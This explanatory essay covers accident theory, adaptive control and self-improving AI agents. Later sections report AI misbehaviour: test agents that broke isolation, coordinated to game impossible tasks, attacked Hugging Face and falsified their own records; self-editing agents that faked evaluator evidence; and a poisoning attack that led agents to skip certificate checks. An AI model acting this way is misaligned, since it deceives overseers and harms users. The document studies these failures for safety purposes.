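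The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads rapidly to the next, with little slack for stopping the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. Perrow argued that where both properties are strong, as in a nuclear plant, some serious accidents are inevitable however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

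Perrow also thought that such systems need conflicting kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central authority and drilled responses, since there is no time to debate, while interactive complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

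A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest. Carrier crews train constantly, check one another's work and reward people who report their own mistakes. Orders normally come down a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. This switch is good evidence against Perrow's claim that an organisation can't be both centralised and decentralised.

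It is weaker evidence that accidents are avoidable, because Perrow's theory allows long stretches without one, and nobody has an agreed measure of complexity or coupling that would show how many to expect. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which appeared to have an excellent safety record. He found many more close calls than the record suggested, some of them caused by the safeguards. In 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. It was flying there partly to watch the radar in case of a Soviet attack. If it had hit the radar, the loss of the radar might have looked to commanders much like an attack.

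Perrow's theory also explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. He didn't count the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, because he blamed them on more ordinary management failures. The Berkeley group's findings are limited in a different way, because carrier crews get good by repeating the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. When the equipment changes every few months, crews have to start much of that practice again.

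### Are deep learning systems like this?

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2023 that deep learning systems are complex adaptive systems and that traditional engineering won't be enough to control them. These systems are networks of many simple units whose connections adjust together during training. Steinhardt compared them to ecosystems, markets and traffic. When a city builds a road to relieve congestion, for example, the road can attract more drivers and bring the congestion back.

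He argued that three standard engineering methods, reliability, modularity and redundancy, each either fail to address the problem or are impractical. His most surprising point is that redundancy protects whatever a system does, including things people want to stop. Engineers add a spare pump so that a plant keeps running when the main one fails. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function without anyone planning it, so a researcher who removes one copy of an unwanted function may find that the behaviour continues.

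The analogy has serious weaknesses. Researchers who have a model's weights can make a thousand copies, try a different intervention on each and then restore the original, which nobody can do with an economy. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer changes them, so many deployed models are not adaptive in the sense used here. Steinhardt's examples also mostly describe a single intervention and its first unwelcome result, whereas central banks and park managers can use feedback from one attempt to adjust the next. Modularity can also be worthwhile without being perfect. The branches of the American government have found ways around the separation of powers, as he noted, but they might have done much worse without it.

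Steinhardt anticipated the objection that a network's units, unlike traders or animals, are not agents with interests. He answered that groups of units might come to act like agents, and that users, other models and the internet form a larger adaptive system around each model. The first answer was speculative, and he acknowledged that networks did not yet commonly resist change or develop their own goals. The second was stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens inside a network. A model with fixed weights can still be part of a complex system if it and other models respond to each other's outputs.

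### Agents that were supposed to be alone

Three years later, a large group of AI agents formed such a system without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files.

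OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They shared what they learned and divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI's software scored the tasks.

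This is emergence in the sense defined above, because OpenAI did not design the division of labour and nobody could have found it in a single agent. The emergence was mostly in the organisation and the ability that came with it, not in the goal. Steinhardt expected complex systems to develop goals that their members don't share, particularly self-preservation and growth. Here the members with impossible tasks already shared a goal, a passing score, and some risked their own scores for the group.

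Tests of single agents could miss behaviour like this, although that is an inference from METR's findings and METR did not test it. Testing an agent alone might well show that it will cheat on an impossible task, but not how it would divide the cheating among hundreds of other agents. Testing agents in pairs would not solve the problem either, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and the behaviour involved much larger groups.

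Small tests can also miss rare behaviour that is likely to occur at scale. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way to reach the others. The chance that at least one agent finds it would be about 1% in a test of 100 agents and about 95% in a run of 30,000. An agent that found it could then tell the rest.

The incident supports Steinhardt's warning about the systems around a model, but it also supports the use of ordinary engineering methods. The isolation was a form of modularity, and it failed because the agents shared something that linked them. If the isolation had held, the group could not have formed. The accident was also not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, at least at the start. The agents began using their main channel on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so people had more than two days to notice and intervene.

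It is less clear whether they could have understood what they saw. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as an early example of the wider risk that more capable agents could form lasting networks outside their operators' computers. The agents in this incident had not formed such networks, and most of the activity on their main channel ended by 13 July, after many of their runs had stopped.

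## Adaptation: controllers that adjust themselves

A machine with only one adjustable number can get out of control if it sets that number itself. Control engineers have studied such machines since the 1950s, mainly because of aircraft. A plane's control surfaces work well in thick air and hardly at all near the top of the atmosphere, so a controller that suits one altitude may be too weak or too violent at another. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) credit a 1957 paper with the earliest engineering version of self-adjusting control.

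### A controller that raises its own gain

Let *x* be the distance between a machine and the position it should hold. Left alone, the error grows at an unknown rate *a*, much as a pencil balanced on its tip falls faster the further it leans. The controller pushes with strength *u*:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so *u* = −*kx*. The number *k* is called the gain. The error then changes at the rate (*a* − *k*)*x*, and it shrinks if *k* is larger than *a*. Since nobody knows *a*, the engineer lets the controller look for a large enough gain by the rule

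*k*′ = *gx*²

where *g* is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. The gain rises as long as there is any error. Once it passes *a*, the error starts to shrink and the gain rises more and more slowly.

To prove that this works, pick any constant *m* larger than *a* and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *m*)²/(2*g*)

This quantity is never negative, and it is large if either the error or the gain is far from where it should be. Its rate of change is

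*V*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *m*)*x*² = (*a* − *m*)*x*²

The gain has cancelled out, and *a* − *m* is negative, so *V* can never grow, and neither *x* nor *k* can grow without bound. Because the gain only rises, it must level off, which it can do only if the error goes to zero. The controller doesn't use *m*, which appears only in the proof, so the engineer doesn't need to know *a*. Engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

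With *a* = 1, *g* = 1, an initial error of 1 and an initial gain of 0, the error first grows to 1.41, then falls below 0.1 after about three seconds. The gain stops at 2.41. A larger initial error would have left a larger gain, about 17 for an initial error of 16. The controller stops adjusting when the error is gone, which doesn't mean it has found the value of *a*.

### Noise and slow motors

The proof assumes that the controller measures *x* perfectly and that its push takes effect at once. Real sensors are noisy, so the measured signal jitters around zero even when the machine is exactly where it should be. Because the rule squares the signal, positive and negative errors both raise the gain, and nothing in the rule lowers it.

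In the ideal model this would be harmless, since every gain above *a* is stable. But real motors take time to respond. Suppose the push passes through two stages, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, which the engineer left out because they seemed too quick to matter. With *a* = 1, the loop's behaviour at a fixed gain depends on the solutions of

0.01*s*³ + 0.19*s*² + 0.8*s* + (*k* − 1) = 0

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. This requires *k* > 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(*k* − 1), so *k* must be between 1 and 16.2. At higher gains, the correction arrives late enough to make the error worse, and the machine swings back and forth about 1.4 times a second, going further each time.

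The two flaws can act together. If *g* = 1 and the measured signal's mean square stays at 0.01, the gain rises by 0.01 every second. Starting from 2, it reaches 16.2 after 1,420 seconds, or about 24 minutes. For most of that time a person watching the error would see nothing unusual, but an alarm set to go off when the gain reaches 10 would give about ten minutes' warning.

Less noise only delays the problem. Because the rule squares the noise, halving it makes the problem take four times as long to appear, and with noise a hundred times smaller, it takes about five months. An engineer could test that machine for weeks and approve it before the problem appeared.

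A steady outside push, such as wind, has a similar effect. If its strength is *d*, the error settles near *d*/(*k* − 1) instead of zero, and the gain keeps climbing, though more slowly as it gets higher. With *d* = 1, the gain takes about 20 minutes to rise from 2 to 16.2.

### From the proofs to the counterexamples

Engineers had a rule for adjusting controllers long before they could prove that such rules keep systems stable. In 1958 Whitaker and others proposed the MIT rule, which moves a parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error. It could make a system unstable, particularly if there was a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers then spent much of 1965 to 1985 basing adaptive rules on Lyapunov functions instead. Between 1978 and 1980 several groups proved that these rules keep a whole class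 of systems stable.

Lena Valavani co-authored one of those proofs and also the work that showed how little they covered in practice. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) tested the new rules on machines with fast internal motions that the designer had ignored and disturbances nobody had measured. Other engineers found errors in the early simulations. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) corrected them and reached the same conclusion.

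The proofs required the designer to know the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a push and its measured effect. In the worked example above, the designer believes this number is one, but it is three. Rohrs and colleagues considered this requirement unrealistic because every physical machine has some fast motion that its model leaves out.

Their main example is a machine that takes about a second to respond, with a hidden part that reacts roughly fifteen times faster. The controller adjusts two gains so that the machine will imitate a model that responds in a third of a second. These are the results of five simulations:

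| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8*t* | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | output settles with an error, then unstable |

The first result is the least troubling. Rohrs and colleagues picked the frequency 16.1 because the loop's response there is exactly half a cycle late, so each correction strengthens the next swing. They also made the command large to save simulation time. A designer who knows about such a frequency can avoid sending commands at it.

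But nobody can choose the disturbances. In the last two simulations, the output looked acceptable while one gain drifted upward, as it does in the worked example. Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every frequency they tried, and argued that any lasting disturbance would cause it, however small. In contrast, a disturbance can make a fixed linear controller inaccurate but not unstable. The researchers concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive rules with confidence.

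*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) caused years of argument. When a journal published it, an editor noted that it had "spurred much discussion" and printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it. The proofs were correct for the machines they described, but the counterexamples showed that a small departure from those machines could remove the guarantee completely.

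### Four repairs and what they cost

Engineers developed several fixes at around the same time. Most change the adjustment rule so that the parameters can't drift, but each loses a guarantee the original rule provided.

A dead zone switches off the adjustment when the measured error is small. If the noise never exceeds 0.2, the controller can leave the gain unchanged whenever the measured error is below 0.2, so noise alone can no longer raise it. This makes the controller less accurate, because it no longer adjusts the gain to reduce an error of 0.15. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey of a related family of controllers, describes this as weakening the goal. For simple systems with bounded disturbances, it proves that the error approaches the dead zone and the gain settles, however wide or narrow the dead zone is.

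Because of the hidden lags, a dead zone that is too narrow can make the loop unstable. With a steady push *d* and a dead zone of width *λ* on each side of zero, the gain *k* in the worked example rises until *d*/(*k* − 1) = *λ*. If *d* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, the gain stops at 11, which is safe. If the engineer halves *λ* to 0.05 to double the accuracy, the gain rises toward 21, and the loop becomes unstable before it gets there. The engineer therefore needs some idea of both the noise and the disturbances before choosing *λ*.

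Bounded parameters are simpler. The engineer sets a ceiling, say 15, that the controller's gain may not exceed. To choose the ceiling, the engineer has to know a range that contains a workable gain, and knowing this may remove the reason for adapting. In the worked example, a fixed gain of 5 keeps the loop stable for every *a* below 5, even with the lags, and no fixed gain works if *a* is 5 or more. An engineer who knew about the lags could have skipped the adaptation. Adaptation is useful on machines like aircraft, where the effect of a given push can change by a large factor.

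In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a controller with bounded parameters can tolerate dynamics its designer left out, provided the machine is linear and the controller can measure its complete state. Sanei and French compared bounding the parameters with using a dead zone, judging each by its worst-case performance while the system settles. Which is better depends on what the designer already knows. The dead zone does better if the designer knows how large the disturbance can be but has only a very wide range for the unknown parameter.

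Leakage makes the gain drain away slowly when the controller isn't using it:

*k*′ = *gx*² − *σk*

where *σ* is a small positive number. The engineer doesn't have to guess a ceiling or a noise level, because any rise now has to compete with the leak. But the leak also works when nothing is wrong. With no noise at all, the gain drains until it falls below *a*, the error grows, and the gain rises again. These slow swings eventually die down at *k* = *a* with a permanent error of √(*σa*/*g*). For *a* = 1, *g* = 1 and *σ* = 0.01 the error is 0.1, where the original rule would have brought it to zero.

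That formula contains *a*, so an engineer who doesn't know *a* can't calculate the error in advance. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) makes this criticism of leakage in general, and adds that the system may behave badly while it is settling and that its parameter estimates become unreliable. Engineers use leakage anyway because the alternative can be worse. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) simulates an adaptive controller with four adjustable parameters and no leakage. Under a persistent disturbance, the controller regulated the output very well, but its parameters grew without limit.

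Persistent excitation keeps the original rule but changes the commands, so that the machine moves in enough different ways for the controller to work out the true parameters. If *x* stays at zero, *a* has no effect, and the controller cannot learn it from any amount of data. This repair is for controllers that estimate the machine's parameters. In the worked example it would only do harm, because shaking the machine would push the gain up faster.

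The drawback is that the controller has to shake the machine to learn about it, and passengers don't want an autopilot to shake the plane. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this as a conflict between probing, which improves the controller's information about the machine, and caution, which keeps the machine steady. Too much of either undermines the other, and Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right balance the "grand goal" of adaptive control.

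Newer designs combine several repairs. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* describes one that avoids the main faults of leakage. It has a dead zone, adjusts more slowly as its gain grows, and responds disproportionately strongly to large errors. Some designs can hold the error below a chosen level when the size of the disturbances or parameters is unknown. They still depend on equations of a known form, with the unknowns in known places.

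### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space after a B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet. Three were built for research at extreme speeds and altitudes. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which helped its pilots a good deal. The plane made 64 flights without a death. On the 65th, on 15 November 1967, it broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

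The MH-96 raised its gain until the control surfaces just began to tremble, then adjusted it to keep the trembling small. Unlike the gain in the worked example, this one had to go down as well as up, because the effect of the control surfaces changed enormously during a flight. If the push in the worked example has an effect *b*, so that *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*, the limit of 16.2 applies to *b* times *k*. A gain of 10 is safe when *b* = 1, but if the plane descends into thicker air and *b* rises to 5, the gain has to fall quickly to below about 3.

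NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a mostly favourable account. Pilots considered the X-15-3 better than its two sister planes, which had conventional controllers, for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. The MH-96 damped the plane's swings earlier in the descent and gave the pilot time to check other instruments. In a simulator it made even badly unstable versions of the plane flyable, and its designers had not needed to know the aerodynamics accurately.

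It also had a serious fault. The control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. A large or sudden command could saturate the electronics and hide the trembling that the MH-96 relied on to set its gain. The gain then rose when it should have fallen, and the resulting oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving back and forth as fast as they could, after which it sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in one could leave no movement for the other. NASA reports that the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights for this reason.

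Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. It began one minute after launch, when sparks from the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbed the plane's electrical system. The program's managers had not required anyone to test the equipment in flight-like conditions. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of the system that damped pitch and roll, but the ground controller kept telling him that the flight looked good.

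Meanwhile the plane's nose was drifting to the right. Adams's attitude indicator had two modes, and he seems to have responded to it as if it were in its normal mode when it was in the less familiar one. The controllers on the ground had no display of the plane's heading. Less than a minute after the highest point of the flight, the plane was flying sideways, and at about 230,000 feet it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

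Adams, the plane's natural stability, or both stopped the spin after about half a minute, leaving the plane upside down in a steep dive. According to NASA's biographical page *Michael J. Adams*, he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate. It failed to lower its gain as the air thickened, and the plane pitched up and down with forces of more than 15 times gravity. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

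The MH-96 therefore played a limited part in the loss of control, but Barshi and colleagues attribute the structural failure that destroyed the plane to the MH-96's oscillation. They also list its gain-control design as a contributing factor earlier in the flight, because it let an electrical fault interfere with the pilot's control. But they think the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground controllers had called it off when the first malfunctions appeared. The official accident board gave more weight to Adams's part, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments.

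Adams could have turned the MH-96 off, and was supposed to when he took manual control about a minute before the spin. The evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the fatal oscillation. Adams was authorised to use the off switch, which worked and was within his reach, but he was flying a damaged plane with misleading instruments and had far too much to do. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* notes that the forces incapacitated him once the shaking became violent. Nobody on the ground could have pressed the switch for him.

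One accident in 65 flights is not enough to tell whether adaptive control was more dangerous than the alternative. The accident also wasn't an example of the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found, but both failures happened because the controller adjusted itself according to a measurement that stopped being a good guide to how close the system was to instability.

### Learning within limits

The controllers above adjust a few numbers. More recent work tries to give similar guarantees for controllers that learn from data either a model of the machine or a complete way of controlling it. Most of this work splits the system into one part that learns and another that limits what the learner may do.

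The worked example shows how such a limit operates. Suppose *x* must stay between −1 and 1, and engineers know only that *a* is somewhere from 0 to 2. A learning program may propose any push it likes, but before the push reaches the machine, a "safety filter" checks it. For positive *x*, the filter allows the push only if

*u* ≤ 1 − 3*x*

and otherwise replaces it with the nearest push that passes. In the worst case, *a* = 2, the error then grows no faster than 1 − *x*, a rate that drops to zero at the boundary, so *x* can't cross it. A mirror-image rule covers negative *x*. The learner can be untrained, mistaken or malicious, and the machine will still stay inside.

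Learning makes the filter less restrictive. At *x* = 0.5, the filter initially requires a push of −0.5 or lower. If data later show that *a* is at most 1.1, the rule becomes *u* ≤ 1 − 2.1*x*, and a push of −0.05 is enough. The learner then has more freedom to do its job well, though the machine is no safer than before.

The guarantee depends on the range for *a* being correct. If the true value is 3, the filter allows pushes that let *x* grow at a constant rate of 1, and the machine can cross the boundary within a second. The motors also have to be strong enough. The filter may require a push of −2 at the boundary, and if the strongest available push is 1.5, the machine can be safe only within a smaller range, from −0.75 to 0.75. This filter, like the original proof, doesn't account for noise and lag. Engineers can build in margins for both, but they have to know roughly how large to make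 them.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that also gathers the data safely. The method starts with a controller that already works in a small region and uses data from inside that region to build a statistical model of the machine. It extends the region only where the model predicts with high confidence that the machine will return. In a simulation, the method improved a neural network that was balancing a pendulum upright, without ever letting the pendulum fall.

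The guarantee holds with high probability if the machine's behaviour varies smoothly by at most a known amount, the statistical model's error estimates are right, and someone supplies the first safe controller. These requirements are reasonable for a pendulum but harder to meet for a machine whose behaviour can change abruptly, as when an aircraft loses part of a wing, because data from before the change may make the model's error estimates too small.

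Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Safe Learning in Robotics* and sorted methods by how strongly they guarantee safety. Some only discourage unsafe behaviour, others keep its probability below a set level, and the strictest prevent it under every disturbance within stated bounds. The strict methods generally need the most prior knowledge of the machine. Engineers accepted the same trade-off with dead zones and ceilings in the 1980s, and some of the techniques are similar. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that changes to an adaptive rule, such as leakage, resemble regularisation, which machine-learning researchers use to keep a model's parameters from growing too large.

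NASA has returned to adaptive control, in a modest form, for its Space Launch System rocket. An adaptive component adjusts the gain of the rocket's conventional flight controller within fixed limits. Engineers could therefore test the system with the gain frozen at different values, as well as running thousands of randomised simulations and looking for extreme cases that would break it. Whether such tests are enough to certify adaptive software is a question for safety engineering.

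The same approach gives the worked example a guarantee that holds despite noise and lag. Suppose engineers know only that *a* lies between 0 and 2. With the two lags, the highest stable gain falls from 20 when *a* = 0 to 12.8 when *a* = 2. If they start the gain at 3 and cap it at 12, every gain the controller can reach is stable for every possible *a*. Because the gain can only rise, it must settle between 3 and 12, and the machine eventually behaves like one with a fixed, stable controller. Bounded noise can make the machine inaccurate but not unstable. A gain that can also fall, like the MH-96's, needs a further argument, because switching rapidly between settings that are each stable can still make a system unstable.

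Engineers can establish all this before they turn the machine on, without predicting the gain it will reach. Adaptation can stay under control in this way when the unknowns have limits and the adjustment rule is fixed. If the machine could raise its own ceiling or replace *k*′ = *gx*² with another rule, engineers could not use the range from 3 to 12 to judge where the gain would end up.

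## Self-improvement: systems that change how they are changed

Some AI agents can already rewrite the rule by which they change, which the adaptive controllers of the 1980s could not do. Such an agent drafts new code for itself, tests each draft and builds its next version on one that scored well. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems by how long a change lasts, what the system may modify, and how much of the process runs without people. One company might let an agent rewrite all of its own code but have an engineer approve every change, while another might let an agent run unattended but edit only a page of notes.

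| System | How long a change lasts | What the system modifies | Self-improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that corrects its own draft | until the conversation ends | one answer | no |
| Agent that stores skills | until someone deletes the skill | its notes and tools | yes |
| Model trained on its own output | as long as anyone uses the model or its descendants | its weights | yes |
| Agent that edits its updater | through later versions | its code, including the part that proposes changes | yes, recursively |

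*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from revising answers to rewriting code. A chatbot whose corrections disappear with the conversation isn't self-improving by the definition used here. It may not correct much either, since earlier work cited in the survey found that without outside feedback, such as a failed test, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

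The agent that stores skills is a borderline case between adaptive and self-improving. If a skill is a setting, the agent is adaptive. But a skill can also be a program that the agent's makers never wrote or imagined. Engineers could list in advance the states allowed by a gain between 3 and 12, but nobody can do that for an agent that stores such programs.

A model trained on its own output produces or collects examples, picks the ones that look best and learns from them. The resulting model then produces the next batch. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count this as self-improvement only if the loop repeats and runs without continuous human correction, though other models may act as teachers or judges. The loop can therefore run entirely without people even if its training procedure never changes. Only the fourth system in the table is recursive.

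### The update cycle

In each round the updater proposes changes, the evaluator selects one, and the system commits it. Write *S*ₙ for the system after *n* rounds, *X*ₙ for the experience it has gathered, *U* for the updater, *J* for the evaluator (the judge) and *C* for the step that installs the chosen change. A simplified version of the formula in Gong and colleagues is then

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *C*(*S*ₙ, *J*(*U*(*S*ₙ, *X*ₙ)))

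If the updater *U* and the evaluator *J* are fixed, an engineer can study them once and learn something about every later version. For example, if the evaluator rejects every draft that fails a certain test, every version the system installs will have passed that test, whatever the updater proposes.

If the system can edit its updater, *U* becomes *U*ₙ, and the kinds of change it proposed last month are a poor guide to next month's. The guarantee from the test still holds, but an updater that gets better at finding high-scoring drafts also gets better at finding drafts that score highly because of a gap in the test.

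If the system can also edit its evaluator, that guarantee disappears. Suppose the self-improving thermostat's evaluator allows the hallway to be up to one degree off its target. A draft that saves a little gas and also widens the tolerance to five degrees will pass, because the current test checks gas and temperature but not changes to the test. Later drafts can then leave the hallway up to five degrees too cold. Each draft has passed the test in force at the time, and the scores keep improving, but scores from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

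### Two systems that rewrite their own code

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for most changes to a real AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive of past agents, and the parent studies the logs of its own failures and edits its own code to add a feature. The resulting child takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but weak agents also have some chance, because their descendants may score well. After 80 iterations, the share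 of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had also become better at editing agents, since progress soon tapered off when the researchers had the original agent write all the changes.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in which the language model's output falsely stated that it had run a software tool. The evaluator gave each candidate a score of up to 2. Candidates could not edit the evaluator, but they could edit the code that produced the evidence it relied on. One candidate scored 2 after only two modifications by changing that evidence, without fixing the fault. Another actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67, so selection by score alone would have favoured the wrong candidate. This happened even though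 the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

The next system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), made the updater itself editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that edits both parts. The researchers let hyperagents practise designing rewards for training a simulated robot and predicting which research papers conferences would accept. They then moved the hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure how well the hyperagents could make improvements, they froze the editing part, let it produce new graders for 50 iterations and recorded how much more accurate the best one was than the initial grader.

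The original editing part achieved a median gain of 0, on a scale where 1 would mean going from no correct grades to all correct. An editing part that had evolved on the other two jobs achieved 0.63. Transferring only the evolved editing part gave 0.62, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10. Almost all of what carried over was the skill of making improvements. The hyperagents had written their own tools for this, including a tracker that compared scores across versions and a memory of which changes had worked.

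Some of that gain came from learning the required answer format, because the first grader scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong one. The head start also shrank with time. When the researchers unfroze the editing part and ran the system for 200 iterations, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the researchers scored them or how the system chose parents. Chen and colleagues found few systems that rewrite their own evaluators and also run without human review.

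### How a fault survives

Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that evade a permission check to get past the same obstacle. One does not retain the workaround after the task ends. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again, and a model later trained on that agent's work may learn it too. Both agents initially fail in the same way, but the second agent's failure becomes part of the system.

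Gong and colleagues explain this by variation, selection and inheritance, the same processes that drive evolution in living things. Suppose an updater proposes 20 drafts in each round, and 5% of all its drafts contain an unsafe shortcut that raises the score. If the evaluator keeps the highest scorer, an unsafe draft wins whenever there is at least one among the 20, which happens with probability

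1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Selection has raised the chance of the fault from 5% to 64% in a single round. A safety check that catches nine out of ten unsafe drafts would lower that to just under 10%. Once selected, the fault lasts because every later draft inherits code that contains the shortcut, and removing the shortcut lowers the score.

Programmers have known of a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson described a way to corrupt a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into software a computer can run. His compiler inserted a security flaw into other programs. When someone used it to build a new compiler from clean source code, it detected that code and corrupted the new compiler too. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether an attacker who controlled only the test tasks could do something similar to self-modifying agents.

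The tasks asked for code that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. The test servers had certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so code passed only if it skipped the check. After several generations, the researchers gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the certificates were valid and skipping the check would only help an eavesdropper.

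Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions in both runs. Runs with valid certificates in the test tasks produced no insecure code. In the poisoned runs, the agents left a standing instruction to skip the certificate check, and later versions inherited it. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system from another group, gave the same results. The original Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt because a fixed prompt told its agents to propose general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. The attack worked on it only after the researchers changed that prompt, and then with only one of the three language models they tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack there but not in the other two systems, so testing the model alone would not have shown whether the agent was safe.

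Roesner and Kohno then took one corrupted agent from each system, removed the poisoned tasks and let it keep evolving. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Hyperagents | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks with valid certificates | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| General security benchmark | 30 | 30 | 27 |
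| Tasks that penalise the flaw | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Clean tasks had no effect because skipping the check does not lower the agent's score when the certificate is valid. The general benchmark included a task on certificates, but its wording often did not trigger the bad instruction, so the agent lost few points for the flaw. Penalising the flaw directly worked much better, but whoever designed the penalties had to know exactly what the flaw was. Under these penalties, the hyperagent deleted the instruction, while the Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a weaker version that applied only in special cases.

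The Self-Improving Coding Agent also has a review committee of three AI judges, which approved the insecure instructions. In one run, the updater called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it. The judges replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the flaw stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a judge focused on security, it approved the first bad change, saying that strict checking would fail the tests, but blocked the next one.

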